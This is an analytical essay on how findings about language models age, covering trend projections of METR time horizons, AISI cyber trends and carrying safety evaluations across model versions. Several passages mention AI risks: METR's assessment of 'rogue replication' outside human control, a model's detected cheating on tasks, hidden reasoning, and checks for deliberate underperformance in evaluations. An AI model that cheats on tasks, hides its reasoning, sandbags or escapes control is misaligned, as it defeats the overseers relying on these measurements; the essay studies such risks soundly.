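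Re-testing successive versions of the same model gives similar evidence of change. *The Moving Target* covers three generations each of the open models Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, on five tests related to trustworthiness. Scores changed from one generation to the next by well over what chance alone would produce. The study counts changes in either direction, so it gives a reason not to reuse an old trust score for a new version, but it doesn't show that newer versions are better.

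### Fake references keep spreading

The finding about invented references has expired by Queen and Zou's rule, but the number of invented references in the scientific literature has grown. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led a check of 21.6 million references in 500,000 papers from physics, chemistry, materials science, engineering and computing. The share of papers with a suspect reference rose from 6.3 per 10,000 in 2023 to 23 per 10,000 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Spider's Web's *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026). Two experts examined 400 of the suspect references and confirmed that 85.8% were fictitious. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) describes a larger audit of 111 million references and conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 invented ones in 2025 alone.

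The two results are compatible. Queen and Zou measured how often a model invents a reference when asked for one, while the audits counted suspect references in published papers. The total can rise while the newest models improve, because more authors use language models and many of them use older ones. Topaz thinks this explanation is probable. Papers also take months to appear, so some of those published in early 2026 used models from 2025. Author error could also account for some of the suspect references. A journal editor would be mistaken to relax checks because "models no longer invent references", even though the statement is nearly true of the best models. Queen and Zou note that a finding can stop holding for the overall trend and remain strong in individual models.

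### How far behind the frontier researchers test

Most experiments in papers about language models have never been repeated. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) instead measured how far the tested models trailed the best ones available at the time. They collected 112,303 records from 2022 to early 2026 that matched terms such as "ChatGPT" and "LLM", and kept the 18,574 that evaluated a named model on an applied task, such as one in medicine, law or coding. For 12,668 papers, they could compare the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) score of the best model tested with that of the highest-scoring model publicly available during the tests. The median gap was 10.45 points, larger than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which are one major version and one price tier apart. The gap between the tested and best available models also grew by about 4 points a year.

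The same audit found a median gap of 3.52 points, about a third as large, among the 746 papers that state when the tests took place and used a model with an ECI score.

One reason for the difference is that most papers do not say when the researchers ran their tests. Gringras and Salahshoor found a date in only 18.4% of the papers they could read in full, so they had to estimate the others. Because the best available model keeps improving, an estimated date that is too late makes the gap too large. If the best model's score rose by 10 points a year, for example, dating a test eight months too late would add almost 7 points to the gap, which is the whole difference between the two medians.

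The 746 papers may also differ from the others because researchers who record their test dates may be more careful in general and more likely to choose a recent model. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an earlier audit of medical papers in leading journals that found 50.9% gave the date, so stated dates may be a sign of stronger journals. Better dates and more careful researchers would each lower the median, and we cannot tell from the two figures alone how much each contributes.

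The lower figure is therefore the better evidence about researchers' choices. In papers with a stated date, they typically used a model somewhat behind the best one available to them. The higher figure covers far more of the literature, but its size depends on estimated dates, so it does not establish that researchers typically work 10 points behind. It does support the general claim that published tests lag behind the frontier, because the gap remains positive without the estimated dates. Neither median includes the time between the test and when someone reads the paper, during which the frontier will have moved again.

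Part of the gap comes from researchers' choice of model, and faster publication would not close that part. For example, a researcher might test GPT-4o-mini, perhaps to save money, when GPT-4o, a stronger model of the same generation, is available.

The general conclusion drawn from a test is usually what goes out of date. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state conclusions about AI or language models in general when the paper tested particular ones. Of the full-text papers on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% disclose whether it was on. A language model extracted these details, and the check across the whole collection compared its output with that of other language models on 150 papers. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a checklist for reporting such details.

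They also warn that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". They repeated none of the experiments, so they do not know how many conclusions a better model would overturn. A weakness reported in a model 15 points behind the frontier may still be present in the best model. In Queen and Zou's study, 11 of the 50 effects persisted or grew. Iacono makes the same point about dates, arguing that a newer model may score about the same on a test that old models already pass, yet cross an important threshold in coding or medical reasoning. He would therefore ask which part of a conclusion depends on the tested system being close to the current one, rather than discount old results by a fixed percentage per year.

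### Medical studies and their older models

Medicine shows the lag most clearly because its studies are the slowest. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) searched the PubMed database for work on language models in healthcare. For 5,775 records, they could calculate the time between the release of the newest model family named and the study's publication. The average rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in the second quarter of 2026.

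Some increase in the lag was unavoidable. ChatGPT was only a few months old in early 2023, so studies of it could not yet lag by much, and a model that gets no further releases grows one quarter older every quarter. Bin Tareaf and colleagues calculated that the average lag would have reached 10.92 quarters if researchers had kept to the mix of model families they used in 2023. Researchers offset 56% of that increase by moving to newer models.

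Randomised trials lagged most among the studies that collected new data. These trials assign the tool to participants by chance, so they give the strongest evidence of whether it helps. The median trial tested a model released 21 months before publication, compared with three months for the median preprint (a paper posted before peer review). After adjustment for publication date, trials used models 4.6 quarters older than ordinary empirical studies did when compared by median, and 1.57 quarters older when compared by average. The difference in averages was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Only 58 trials named a model, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size.

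Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that trial researchers choose older models when they could choose newer ones, and that slow research is not the main cause of the lag. Among studies of model families still receiving new releases, trials and preprints had almost the same lag. However, 62% of trials used a family its developer had discontinued, compared with 16% of preprints.

This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. A two-year trial that began in 2023 with the version of ChatGPT then available would fall into the discontinued group because it was slow. The measure of lag may also hide delay in the other group. It appears to date each model family by its latest release, since the lag grows about twice as fast in a check that assumes every study used the earliest. If so, a trial that spent two years testing an early GPT-4 could look nearly current if OpenAI had released another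 GPT-4 model in the meantime. Only 22 trials named a family still under development, which Bin Tareaf and colleagues accept is too few to rule out an effect of slow timelines.

Readers often cannot correct for the lag themselves, because half of the trials that named a model gave no version, access date or other detail precise enough to identify what the researchers tested.

### METR's trial of software developers

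Findings about people's work may last longer, as Iacono expects, but he adds that the model is still part of what such a study tests. A METR trial shows how much this can matter. Between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects for the trial. They listed their tasks in advance, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI tools on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Bowley (2026) recalls in *METR's developer productivity research* that the developers had believed the tools were speeding them up.

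METR began a second trial in August 2025 to see how the effect was changing. It recruited 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February and warned that they were unreliable.

| Trial | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
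| Late 2025, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero change, so these figures do not establish that AI made the developers faster. The shift among returning developers is harder to attribute to chance, because the two estimates are a little more than two standard errors apart by a rough calculation from the intervals. But METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who came back and what they chose to work on.

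The more serious problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI helped most, so METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than it measured. Some developers who used several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on other things while they waited. Partly from conversations with participants, METR judges that AI tools probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

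The 19% figure still describes those developers using the tools of early 2025, and nothing in the second trial shows that METR measured it wrongly. It became outdated as an answer to whether AI slows programmers down because, during 2025, developers adopted agentic tools such as Claude Code and Codex, which carry out whole tasks. METR had no reliable number to replace it.

The old result was also much better known than the update. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* assumes that every reader remembers the first result, which had been "all over the place", but the blogger had found the February post only that day. Some people who reported the second trial got it wrong. In April, Bowley corrected posts claiming that METR had now found an 18% gain in productivity. Those posts used the figure for 10 returning developers and left out both the interval and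 METR's warning. Birchtree's and Bowley's blog posts cannot show how common either error was, but they illustrate why an outdated figure can survive a correction, because "19% slower" is easier to repeat than "probably faster now, by an amount we could not measure".

### Slow studies and quick ones

Models go out of date before careful studies of them are finished. Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimate that developers replace a model family every six to nine months and that a randomised trial takes one to two years. The leading model changes even more often. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead on the ECI has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median leader kept it for about seven weeks.

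Scientists also stop using models sooner than they used to. In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović (2026) tracked 62 models through the papers that used them as research tools. Use of models released in 2019 peaked after about four years, while use of those released in 2023 peaked after a year and a half. The comparison includes recent models only if their use has already peaked, which biases it towards short lifespans, but Trišović reports that the trend still holds in a check that sets a minimum age. A two-year trial may therefore report on a model that other researchers have already started to drop.

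A model usually loses first place within weeks, but even the findings that stopped holding in Queen and Zou's study had lasted more than a year on average. Some critics conclude that academic publishing is too slow to be useful for assessing AI systems. In *A new paper compares Gemini with Open evidence with ChatGPT*, Prasad dismisses a Nature Medicine comparison of medical AI tools as obsolete on the day it appeared, because the last tests were four months old. He has a point about which tool is best, since a new release can change a ranking overnight, but four months is much too short a limit for findings in general.

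Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, gives a better example of the harm delay causes. A paper in PLOS One in April 2026 reported that doctoral students outperform generative AI on written assessments, but the study tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Turner objects to drawing a general conclusion from the experiment, not to the experiment itself. He advises researchers to post their results before peer review, or even to skip the review when the results would be out of date by the time it ended.

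The advice to post papers sooner has drawbacks. The researchers who checked their own seven claims found one still strongly supported. A careful second reader can catch errors like theirs, and posting the paper sooner would only have spread them faster. Independent work also matters for oversight. In Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026), the law professor Julia Powles argues that without peer-reviewed studies, the only checks on AI systems are those inside the companies that build them.

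How quickly a finding goes out of date depends on what the study measured. Axios describes an Oxford University study in which people often got wrong health advice from AI. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose objected that it had used only GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all of them old by the time of publication. But most of the wrong advice resulted from how people asked their questions, which a better model would not automatically fix. A better model might respond with better follow-up questions, so the result needs retesting, but it is less likely to be out of date than a score on a medical exam.

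Researchers can also plan for the model to change. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest that a trial could commit in advance to the newest model available and adapt, or treat the model as a replaceable part of the tool under study. Replacing the model halfway through would keep the trial current, but the result would mix the effects of two models.

METR's experience gives another reason not to wait for a perfect study: randomised comparisons need people willing to work without the tool, and they become harder to find as the tool improves. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and experiments in which it sets the tasks itself. It could also assign each developer to work either always or never with AI. That would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but it would drive away even more of those who refuse to work without AI.

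## Projecting a measured trend forward

When a new measurement would come too late, people often start from the last one and assume that AI systems will keep improving at the same rate. These projections usually treat growth as exponential, meaning that ability doubles in equal periods of time. METR made such a projection for OpenAI's models in November 2025, and enough models have appeared since to check it.

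### The arithmetic of doubling

Suppose the time horizon is H today and doubles every d days. After t days the projected horizon is

H × 2^(t/d),

and it reaches a threshold T after

t = d × log₂(T/H) days.

Here log₂(T/H) is the number of doublings remaining. METR put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 75 to 350 minutes. The table uses an illustrative threshold of 40 hours, about one working week, which METR's report on the model does not name. It gives the waiting time for two doubling times, 207 days (a little under seven months) and 89 days (METR's estimate for growth since 2024).

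| Starting horizon | Doublings to 40 hours | Wait at 207 days per doubling | Wait at 89 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 minutes (bottom of interval) | 5.00 | 1,035 days | 445 days |
| 162 minutes (central estimate) | 3.89 | 805 days | 346 days |
| 350 minutes (top of interval) | 2.78 | 575 days | 247 days |

METR published the estimate on November 19, 2025. A projection from the central estimate reaches the threshold in February 2028 at the slow rate and at the end of October 2026 at the fast rate. At the fast rate, starting from the top of the interval gives an earlier date, late July 2026.

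An error in the starting horizon shifts the projected date for any threshold by the same number of days. If the true horizon was 350 minutes instead of 162, each threshold arrives 99 days sooner at the fast rate and 230 days sooner at the slow one. An error in the doubling time changes the wait proportionally, so it matters more for longer projections. Over six months, the two doubling times give horizons that differ by a factor of 2.3, about as much as 162 minutes differs from 350. Over a year, they differ by a factor of 5. A six-month projection therefore depends about equally on the starting horizon and the doubling time, while a longer one depends mostly on the doubling time.

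### METR's six-month projection for OpenAI

In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR tried to estimate the most capable AI that OpenAI might build in the following six months. It considered two dangers: AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold or otherwise sets off a rapid rise in capability, and "rogue replication" by AI systems outside human control.

METR first checked whether the new model was on trend. Its horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes was slightly longer than GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's original time-horizon paper had reported a long-run doubling time of seven months and a more recent one of four months, and the new result fell between the predictions of those two trends. METR also looked for reasons why it might have underestimated the model. Counting detected cheating as success would have raised the horizon to 3 hours 50 minutes. Doing that and excluding seven faulty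 tasks would have raised it to about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval reaching 17.4 hours. METR considered even that "far from concerning". The check could have detected a large jump but not a moderate change of pace, because the result was within the 95% confidence intervals of both trends.

To project the trend forward, METR resampled its data many times, each time estimating the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and how fast the horizons of OpenAI's models were growing. It moved the starting point back by 60 days because OpenAI could have had a similar model in internal use before the release. For each future date, it took the value that 97.5% of the projections fell below. For April 2026, this was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR thought most other ways of doing the calculation would give less than 20 hours, so it used 20 hours as its upper bound.

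The extrapolation was less extreme than it may appear. Starting from the central estimate, keeping the 60-day head start and assuming a doubling every 90 to 96 days gives the same 13 hours 25 minutes. Two months later, METR's central estimate of the growth rate since 2024, across all developers, was slightly faster.

Finally, METR considered whether a 20-hour horizon would be dangerous, and concluded that a tenfold speedup and rogue replication were both unlikely at that level. A model with that horizon would still fail most tasks that take an expert longer than 20 hours, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by playing it. Its 80% horizon would be about a quarter as long, so it would fail more than a fifth of day-long tasks. A tenfold speedup would require almost complete automation, since checking and correcting AI-written code can take more than a tenth of the time needed to write it.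 Rogue replication would require an agent to work reliably while police and fraud investigators tried to stop it, and METR had found that agents usually do worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks. This step is the hardest to check because METR did not specify what length of horizon would be dangerous.

METR attached several conditions to its conclusion:

- There would be no exceptional algorithmic breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power. METR said it could not rule these out.
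- The projection covered six months of development at OpenAI and only the two dangers above. It did not cover misuse, biological weapons, persuasion or sabotage within an AI company.
- The model had no new architecture, training incentives or means of action that would change the risk.
- OpenAI had told METR that it had not suppressed the relevant abilities, had not trained the model directly to hide its reasoning, and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR assumed these statements were true and did not verify them.
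- OpenAI had given METR confidential information that supported the assumptions behind the 20-hour bound. Readers cannot check it.

METR also noted that it had been making such projections for only about eight months. Its earlier report on GPT-5 had covered any "incremental" development, defined as an improvement no larger than the one from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5. METR later recognised that this was circular, since it limited the forecast to improvements already assumed to be small. Defining the forecast by a period of time instead made it testable.

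### What models had reached by May 2026

These are the figures on METR's chart for the main models released between the projection and May 2026.

| Model | Developer | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | December 2025 | 6 hours 34 minutes |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | February 2026 | 6 hours 30 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | March 2026 | 5 hours 42 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes |
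| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | March 2026 | 5 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | Anthropic | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

OpenAI's highest measured horizon was less than half the projected ceiling of 13 hours 25 minutes, so the projection held for the models it can be checked against. The change of task suite does not weaken this result, because GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also has a longer horizon on the newer suite, at 3 hours 57 minutes. Raising the projection in the same proportion gives a ceiling of about 19.6 hours.

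There is less evidence about the models that METR had not measured. METR had no figure for GPT-5.5, and the 60-day shift was meant to account for models the company had not yet released. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in June, so OpenAI would have had it in late April if the delay was 60 days. Its horizon under METR's standard rule, 11.3 hours, is below the projected ceiling, but METR did not consider that figure robust. METR's projection may have been right about OpenAI's unreleased models, but these data cannot confirm it.

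The result for other developers was different. Claude Opus 4.6 came close to 13 hours 25 minutes in February, and METR's estimate for Mythos Preview exceeded it in March, four months after the projection. This was not an error in METR's report, which made no claim about Anthropic, but the figure was too low to serve as a ceiling for AI in general. The estimate of "at least 16 hours" does not show whether Mythos Preview also exceeded the converted ceiling of 19.6 hours.

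A single developer's progress is also uneven. OpenAI's measured horizons did not rise between December and March, although an 89-day doubling time would have roughly doubled them. Some of this is measurement noise, but it shows that a projected ceiling that proves correct is weak evidence for the growth rate used to project it.

### How the fitting period changes the doubling time

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that growth might have accelerated in 2024. When METR introduced its larger task suite in January 2026, it calculated doubling times for three periods.

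| Models included | Old suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Yearly growth at the 1.1 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The matching figures in the first row don't show that the two suites agree, because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and both calculations use the same old results for those models. For the period since 2023, the new suite gives faster growth because it lowered the scores of older models and raised those of newer ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and so measure a slightly different trend.

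These figures also predate METR's March correction, but that makes little difference. If the correction had cut the newest horizons by 20% and left those from early 2024 unchanged, the 89-day doubling time would have become about 93 days.

The choice of period matters much more. A short period includes fewer models, but a long one averages over years in which AI developers used different methods, so it reflects present conditions less well. The essay *METR Time Horizons* points out that only six data points supported METR's first suggestion of a speedup. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. This is presumably because companies can multiply a small budget much faster than a large one.

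The 89-day doubling time may also be too short for projections that start from several hours. At the start of 2024 the best models had horizons of about four minutes, so several of their doublings since then fell between 2 and 30 minutes, where Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises as tasks get longer. Above that range, METR's table lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes in November, a doubling about every 113 days. Two models are not enough to establish a rate, but slower growth above 30 minutes is what Fithian's result would lead us to expect.

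Uncertainty about the human task times matters less, since it changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation of ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. He could not test whether METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people. If it did, their faster times would make those tasks look shorter than they are, and true growth would be quicker than METR's figures suggest.

### The British cyber trend

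In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI models can complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Task length would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. The later estimate covers only the period since reasoning models appeared in late 2024, and the earlier one was based on even fewer models. Part of the change may therefore come from the data used rather than from faster progress during those three months.

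AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the new doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when the institute recalculated it leaving out one model at a time. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both did much better than either trend had predicted. The recalculation tested only whether a single past result determined the trend line, so it could not show whether the next model would follow it.

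AISI could not say how far above the trend Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were. Its time horizons use an 80% success rate and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Within the token limit, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon. AISI also cautioned that its curve was not a prediction.

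AISI's tests of Mythos Preview also show that a trend based on release dates can miss progress between releases. A later version of the model completed both of AISI's simulated attacks on company networks, one in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

### Forecasts that can now be scored

Some forecasters have predicted a particular score by a particular date. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six methods by backtesting them on 38 language models. They then used release dates to predict a general rating of models from human judgements, and used that rating to predict benchmark scores. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from the same year, described very rapid progress, and a forum post by tdko compared two of its predictions with results from August 2025. A third set of forecasts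 concerns tasks that a model must answer without writing out its reasoning. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, the forecasters check their own predictions, made from data up to April 2026, against an OpenAI model released that September. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning.)

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Pimpale and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 87% for the best agents by the start of 2026 | 77.9% in November 2025, 80.8% in February 2026 |
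| *AI 2027*, SWE-bench Verified | 85% by the end of August 2025 | About 75% |
| *AI 2027*, 80% time horizon | About 4 hours at the end of 2025 | 55 minutes (GPT-5.2) |
| Horizon without written reasoning | Over 7 minutes by 2028, 30 minutes by the end of the decade | Probably 15 to 40 minutes in September 2026 |

In the first row, the November score belongs to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, as *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max* reports, and the February score belongs to Claude Opus 4.6. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecast might be too low because it did not allow for models using more computing power on each answer, but it was too high. One possible reason is that percentage scores tend to level off before 100%, because the last unsolved tasks are often faulty. The same study also predicted 54% for ordinary agents with little elicitation, but whether that was accurate depends on which agents count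 as ordinary.

The forecast for answers without written reasoning was far too low. GPT-6 Astra passed the level forecast for 2028 more than a year early and may already have reached the level expected for the end of the decade. The range of estimates for its level is wide because the model solved nearly everything in the test.

The errors go in both directions, so a forecaster could not have corrected them all by adding a fixed amount. There are also too few forecasts here to calculate a success rate, and people may be more likely to write about striking misses.

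According to Aigazine, Epoch AI used the ECI to predict METR's results for three models from late 2025: 4.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro, 3.5 for GPT-5.2 and 2.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's figures on the newer suite were about 4.0, 6.6 and 5.3 hours respectively, so the model predicted to come first came last. The change of suite can't explain this, because it generally raised recent models' scores, and Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than predicted. The ECI had closely matched METR's earlier results (an R² of 0.92), but a close match across models of very different ability does not mean the method can rank three similar ones.

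### Steady growth and sudden breaks

The best argument for trend lines is that growth has been fairly regular for years. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR does not fit an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, and without one, small differences in the data would produce very different ceilings. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth on nine existing benchmarks, though many of those horizons lie outside the range of task lengths in the benchmarks. Newsroom America reports that METR's November 2026 update, which used much longer tasks, found continued exponential growth in some abilities.

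But the growth rate has changed. Epoch AI found that the best score on the ECI began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% that October, at about the time reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI has since measured a steady rise of 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not reason. Projecting the 6-point rate for two years would have given a score 16 points too low, an error twice the size of the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

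The trend may have broken again in October 2025. METR, which investigated inside Anthropic, estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). The speedup on Anthropic's own index of benchmark results was 1.9-fold (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

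This seems to conflict with Epoch AI's steady 14 points a year, but the two results cover different models. Epoch AI tracks the best public models from all developers, while METR also had results for three unreleased Anthropic models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and otherwise unchanged growth, but that the unreleased ones rule this out. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking this properly. METR cautions that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look like a larger change than it was.

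If the growth of time horizons sped up by the same factor, the doubling time would fall from four months to two, and time horizons would grow 8-fold in six months instead of 2.8-fold. METR's method for OpenAI could not have allowed for this, because its range came from resampling past results. That range covered uncertainty about the past growth rate but not the chance that the rate would change.

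The tests also limit how far anyone can project a trend. METR's suite stopped giving reliable results at 16 hours and AISI's longest task takes 12, so neither could show whether growth continued at the same rate beyond those points. Adding longer tasks solves this only partly, because changing the tasks also changes the measured growth rate, as it did in January 2026. A correct forecast of a benchmark score can still be a poor forecast of useful work. Naam reports that from June to October 2026, the length of OpenAI's own research tasks that agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

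Projection is therefore most defensible when it covers a few months, applies to models from the same developer, and sets a ceiling based on the fastest plausible growth. METR's report came close to meeting these conditions, and no OpenAI model that METR had measured by May exceeded its ceiling. Projection is much weaker for predicting when models will cross a threshold several doublings away. In the 40-hour example, the possible dates run from July 2026 to September 2028 even if growth stays within the range set by the two doubling times. To be safe, a developer would have had to plan for the earliest date and measure again before then.

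## Carrying a result over to a new or modified model

Developers often have a new model but full test results only for an older one. Testing everything again can take weeks, so they may argue from the old results that the new model is safe too. Unlike a trend projection, this argument is about a model that already exists, so someone with access could test it.

### The argument and its numbers

Suppose a developer has fully tested model A and wants to make a claim about model B. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

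1. Model A is m points below the capability threshold.
2. Model B is at most d points better than model A.
3. d is smaller than m.
4. Therefore, model B is below the threshold.

If T is the threshold and b is model B's ability, then

b ≤ T − m + d,

which is less than T whenever d is less than m. With a threshold of 60 points, for example, a score of 50 for A and a difference of at most 4 put B at 54 or lower.

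The logic is valid, so a wrong conclusion must come from a wrong number. The margin m also has to cover errors in A's score. If weak elicitation made A look e points less able than it was, the argument works only if d + e is smaller than m. In the example, an error of 7 points would make the argument fail, because 4 + 7 is more than the margin of 10. Better tools and prompts found since the test also use up the margin.

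Thresholds in safety policies are usually descriptions, such as "significant help to a novice", rather than scores, so developers pick a score to stand for the description. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model has to find the mistakes in 52 laboratory procedures. OpenAI treats 36.4% as an indicative threshold because that was the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts with PhDs. If a model scores 10 points below that threshold, developers still have to judge how far it is from being able to help someone make a weapon.

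### How much better is the new model?

The difference d is the hardest to support because the argument is meant to avoid testing B fully. In the relative capability assessments described by the Frontier Model Forum, developers estimate d from quick benchmarks, preferably ones that correlate with the dangerous ability and that the best models have not saturated. To make the comparison fair, they prompt both models in the same way, test them at similar stages of development, and check whether low scores come from refusals or deliberate underperformance.

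How much a gain matters depends on how close A is to the threshold. If A is far below it, the Forum considers a modest gain acceptable without deeper testing, because even a large measurement error would not bring B close. Near the threshold, a small benchmark gain could reflect meaningful progress towards the dangerous ability. The Forum also warns that a new ability, such as operating a computer or reasoning at length, may need its own assessment even if the model scores lower than older ones on ordinary benchmarks.

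Shared weights and similar training are weaker evidence of what a new or modified model can do than its own test scores. They make a large difference from the earlier model less likely, but they do not measure the difference.

Even direct comparisons can give different values for d. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), the report published with that model, includes two sets of hacking tests. OpenAI used simulated computer networks and gave each model 16 attempts at each scenario, counting one success as a pass. On the four scenarios with results for both models, GPT-5 passed none and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed all four. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, used its own set of 41 challenges. GPT-5 solved 29 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 26.

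The likely explanation is compaction, a feature that lets the newer model keep working after it fills its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). OpenAI let the model use up to ten context windows. Irregular had access to the feature but not enough time to experiment with it. The challenges also differed, so compaction may not explain the whole gap. METR found no significant benefit from compaction in its own tests. But a developer who had only Irregular's results would have concluded that d was zero or negative, while OpenAI's tests showed a large improvement.

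### Results that OpenAI reused

OpenAI carries over several kinds of result in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and its card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and gives brief reasons for doing so.

| What OpenAI carried over | Applied to | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Most safety results for GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Same underlying model at a different setting |
| Result on professional-level hacking challenges for GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 had already saturated the test |
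| Outside tests of pre-release checkpoints | Released GPT-5.5 | Most of the checkpoints were "representative" |
| High classification in biology for GPT-5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Same treatment as GPT-5 |

GPT-5.5 Pro has the same weights as GPT-5.5 but uses more computing power on each answer by working in parallel. OpenAI tests it separately only where it judges that this setting could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi considers this fine in most cases.

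The separate tests show that the setting can matter more than a new version. On a biochemistry test, GPT-5.4 scored 30.97%, GPT-5.5 scored 32.32% and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.26%, so switching to Pro added about five times as many points as moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. On a multiple-choice test of the practical know-how needed to make a biological weapon, GPT-5.5 scored below the expert baseline of 80%, while Pro scored 81.67%. Using GPT-5.5's result to estimate Pro's would have wrongly placed Pro below the baseline.

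This made no difference to the safeguards, because OpenAI already treated both as High in biology, the level at which its safety framework requires extra protection. It suggests that a developer should test the strongest setting and apply the result to weaker ones. Since the weights are the same, a limit on what Pro can do should also hold for GPT-5.5 with less computing power. Inferring Pro's limits from GPT-5.5's results requires an estimate of what the extra computing power adds. The hacking test is too saturated to provide that estimate, so OpenAI lost little by leaving Pro out of it.

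### Fine-tuned versions

Fine-tuning a model for one purpose can make it better at something else. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* reports that GPT-5.2-Codex, a version of GPT-5.2 optimised for programming, has "significantly stronger cybersecurity capabilities". OpenAI tested the new version and judged it still below the High capability threshold for cybersecurity. It could not safely have assumed this from GPT-5.2's results, because finding and exploiting software flaws requires many of the same skills as writing software.

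Fine-tuning can also affect safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* recommends repeating safeguard tests after further fine-tuning, after changes to the training data or protections, and when a developer adds a tool or builds the model into a larger system. Anyone who considers only ability when carrying over a result would miss a version that is no more capable than the original but refuses fewer dangerous requests.

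### Early checkpoints and updated models

Outside testers often have to start before a developer has finished the model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 between April 2 and 9, 2026, two weeks before OpenAI published its system card. The checkpoints differed slightly from the released model, so SecureBio planned to repeat the tests and report any differences. SecureBio again worked with a "representative launch candidate" for its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

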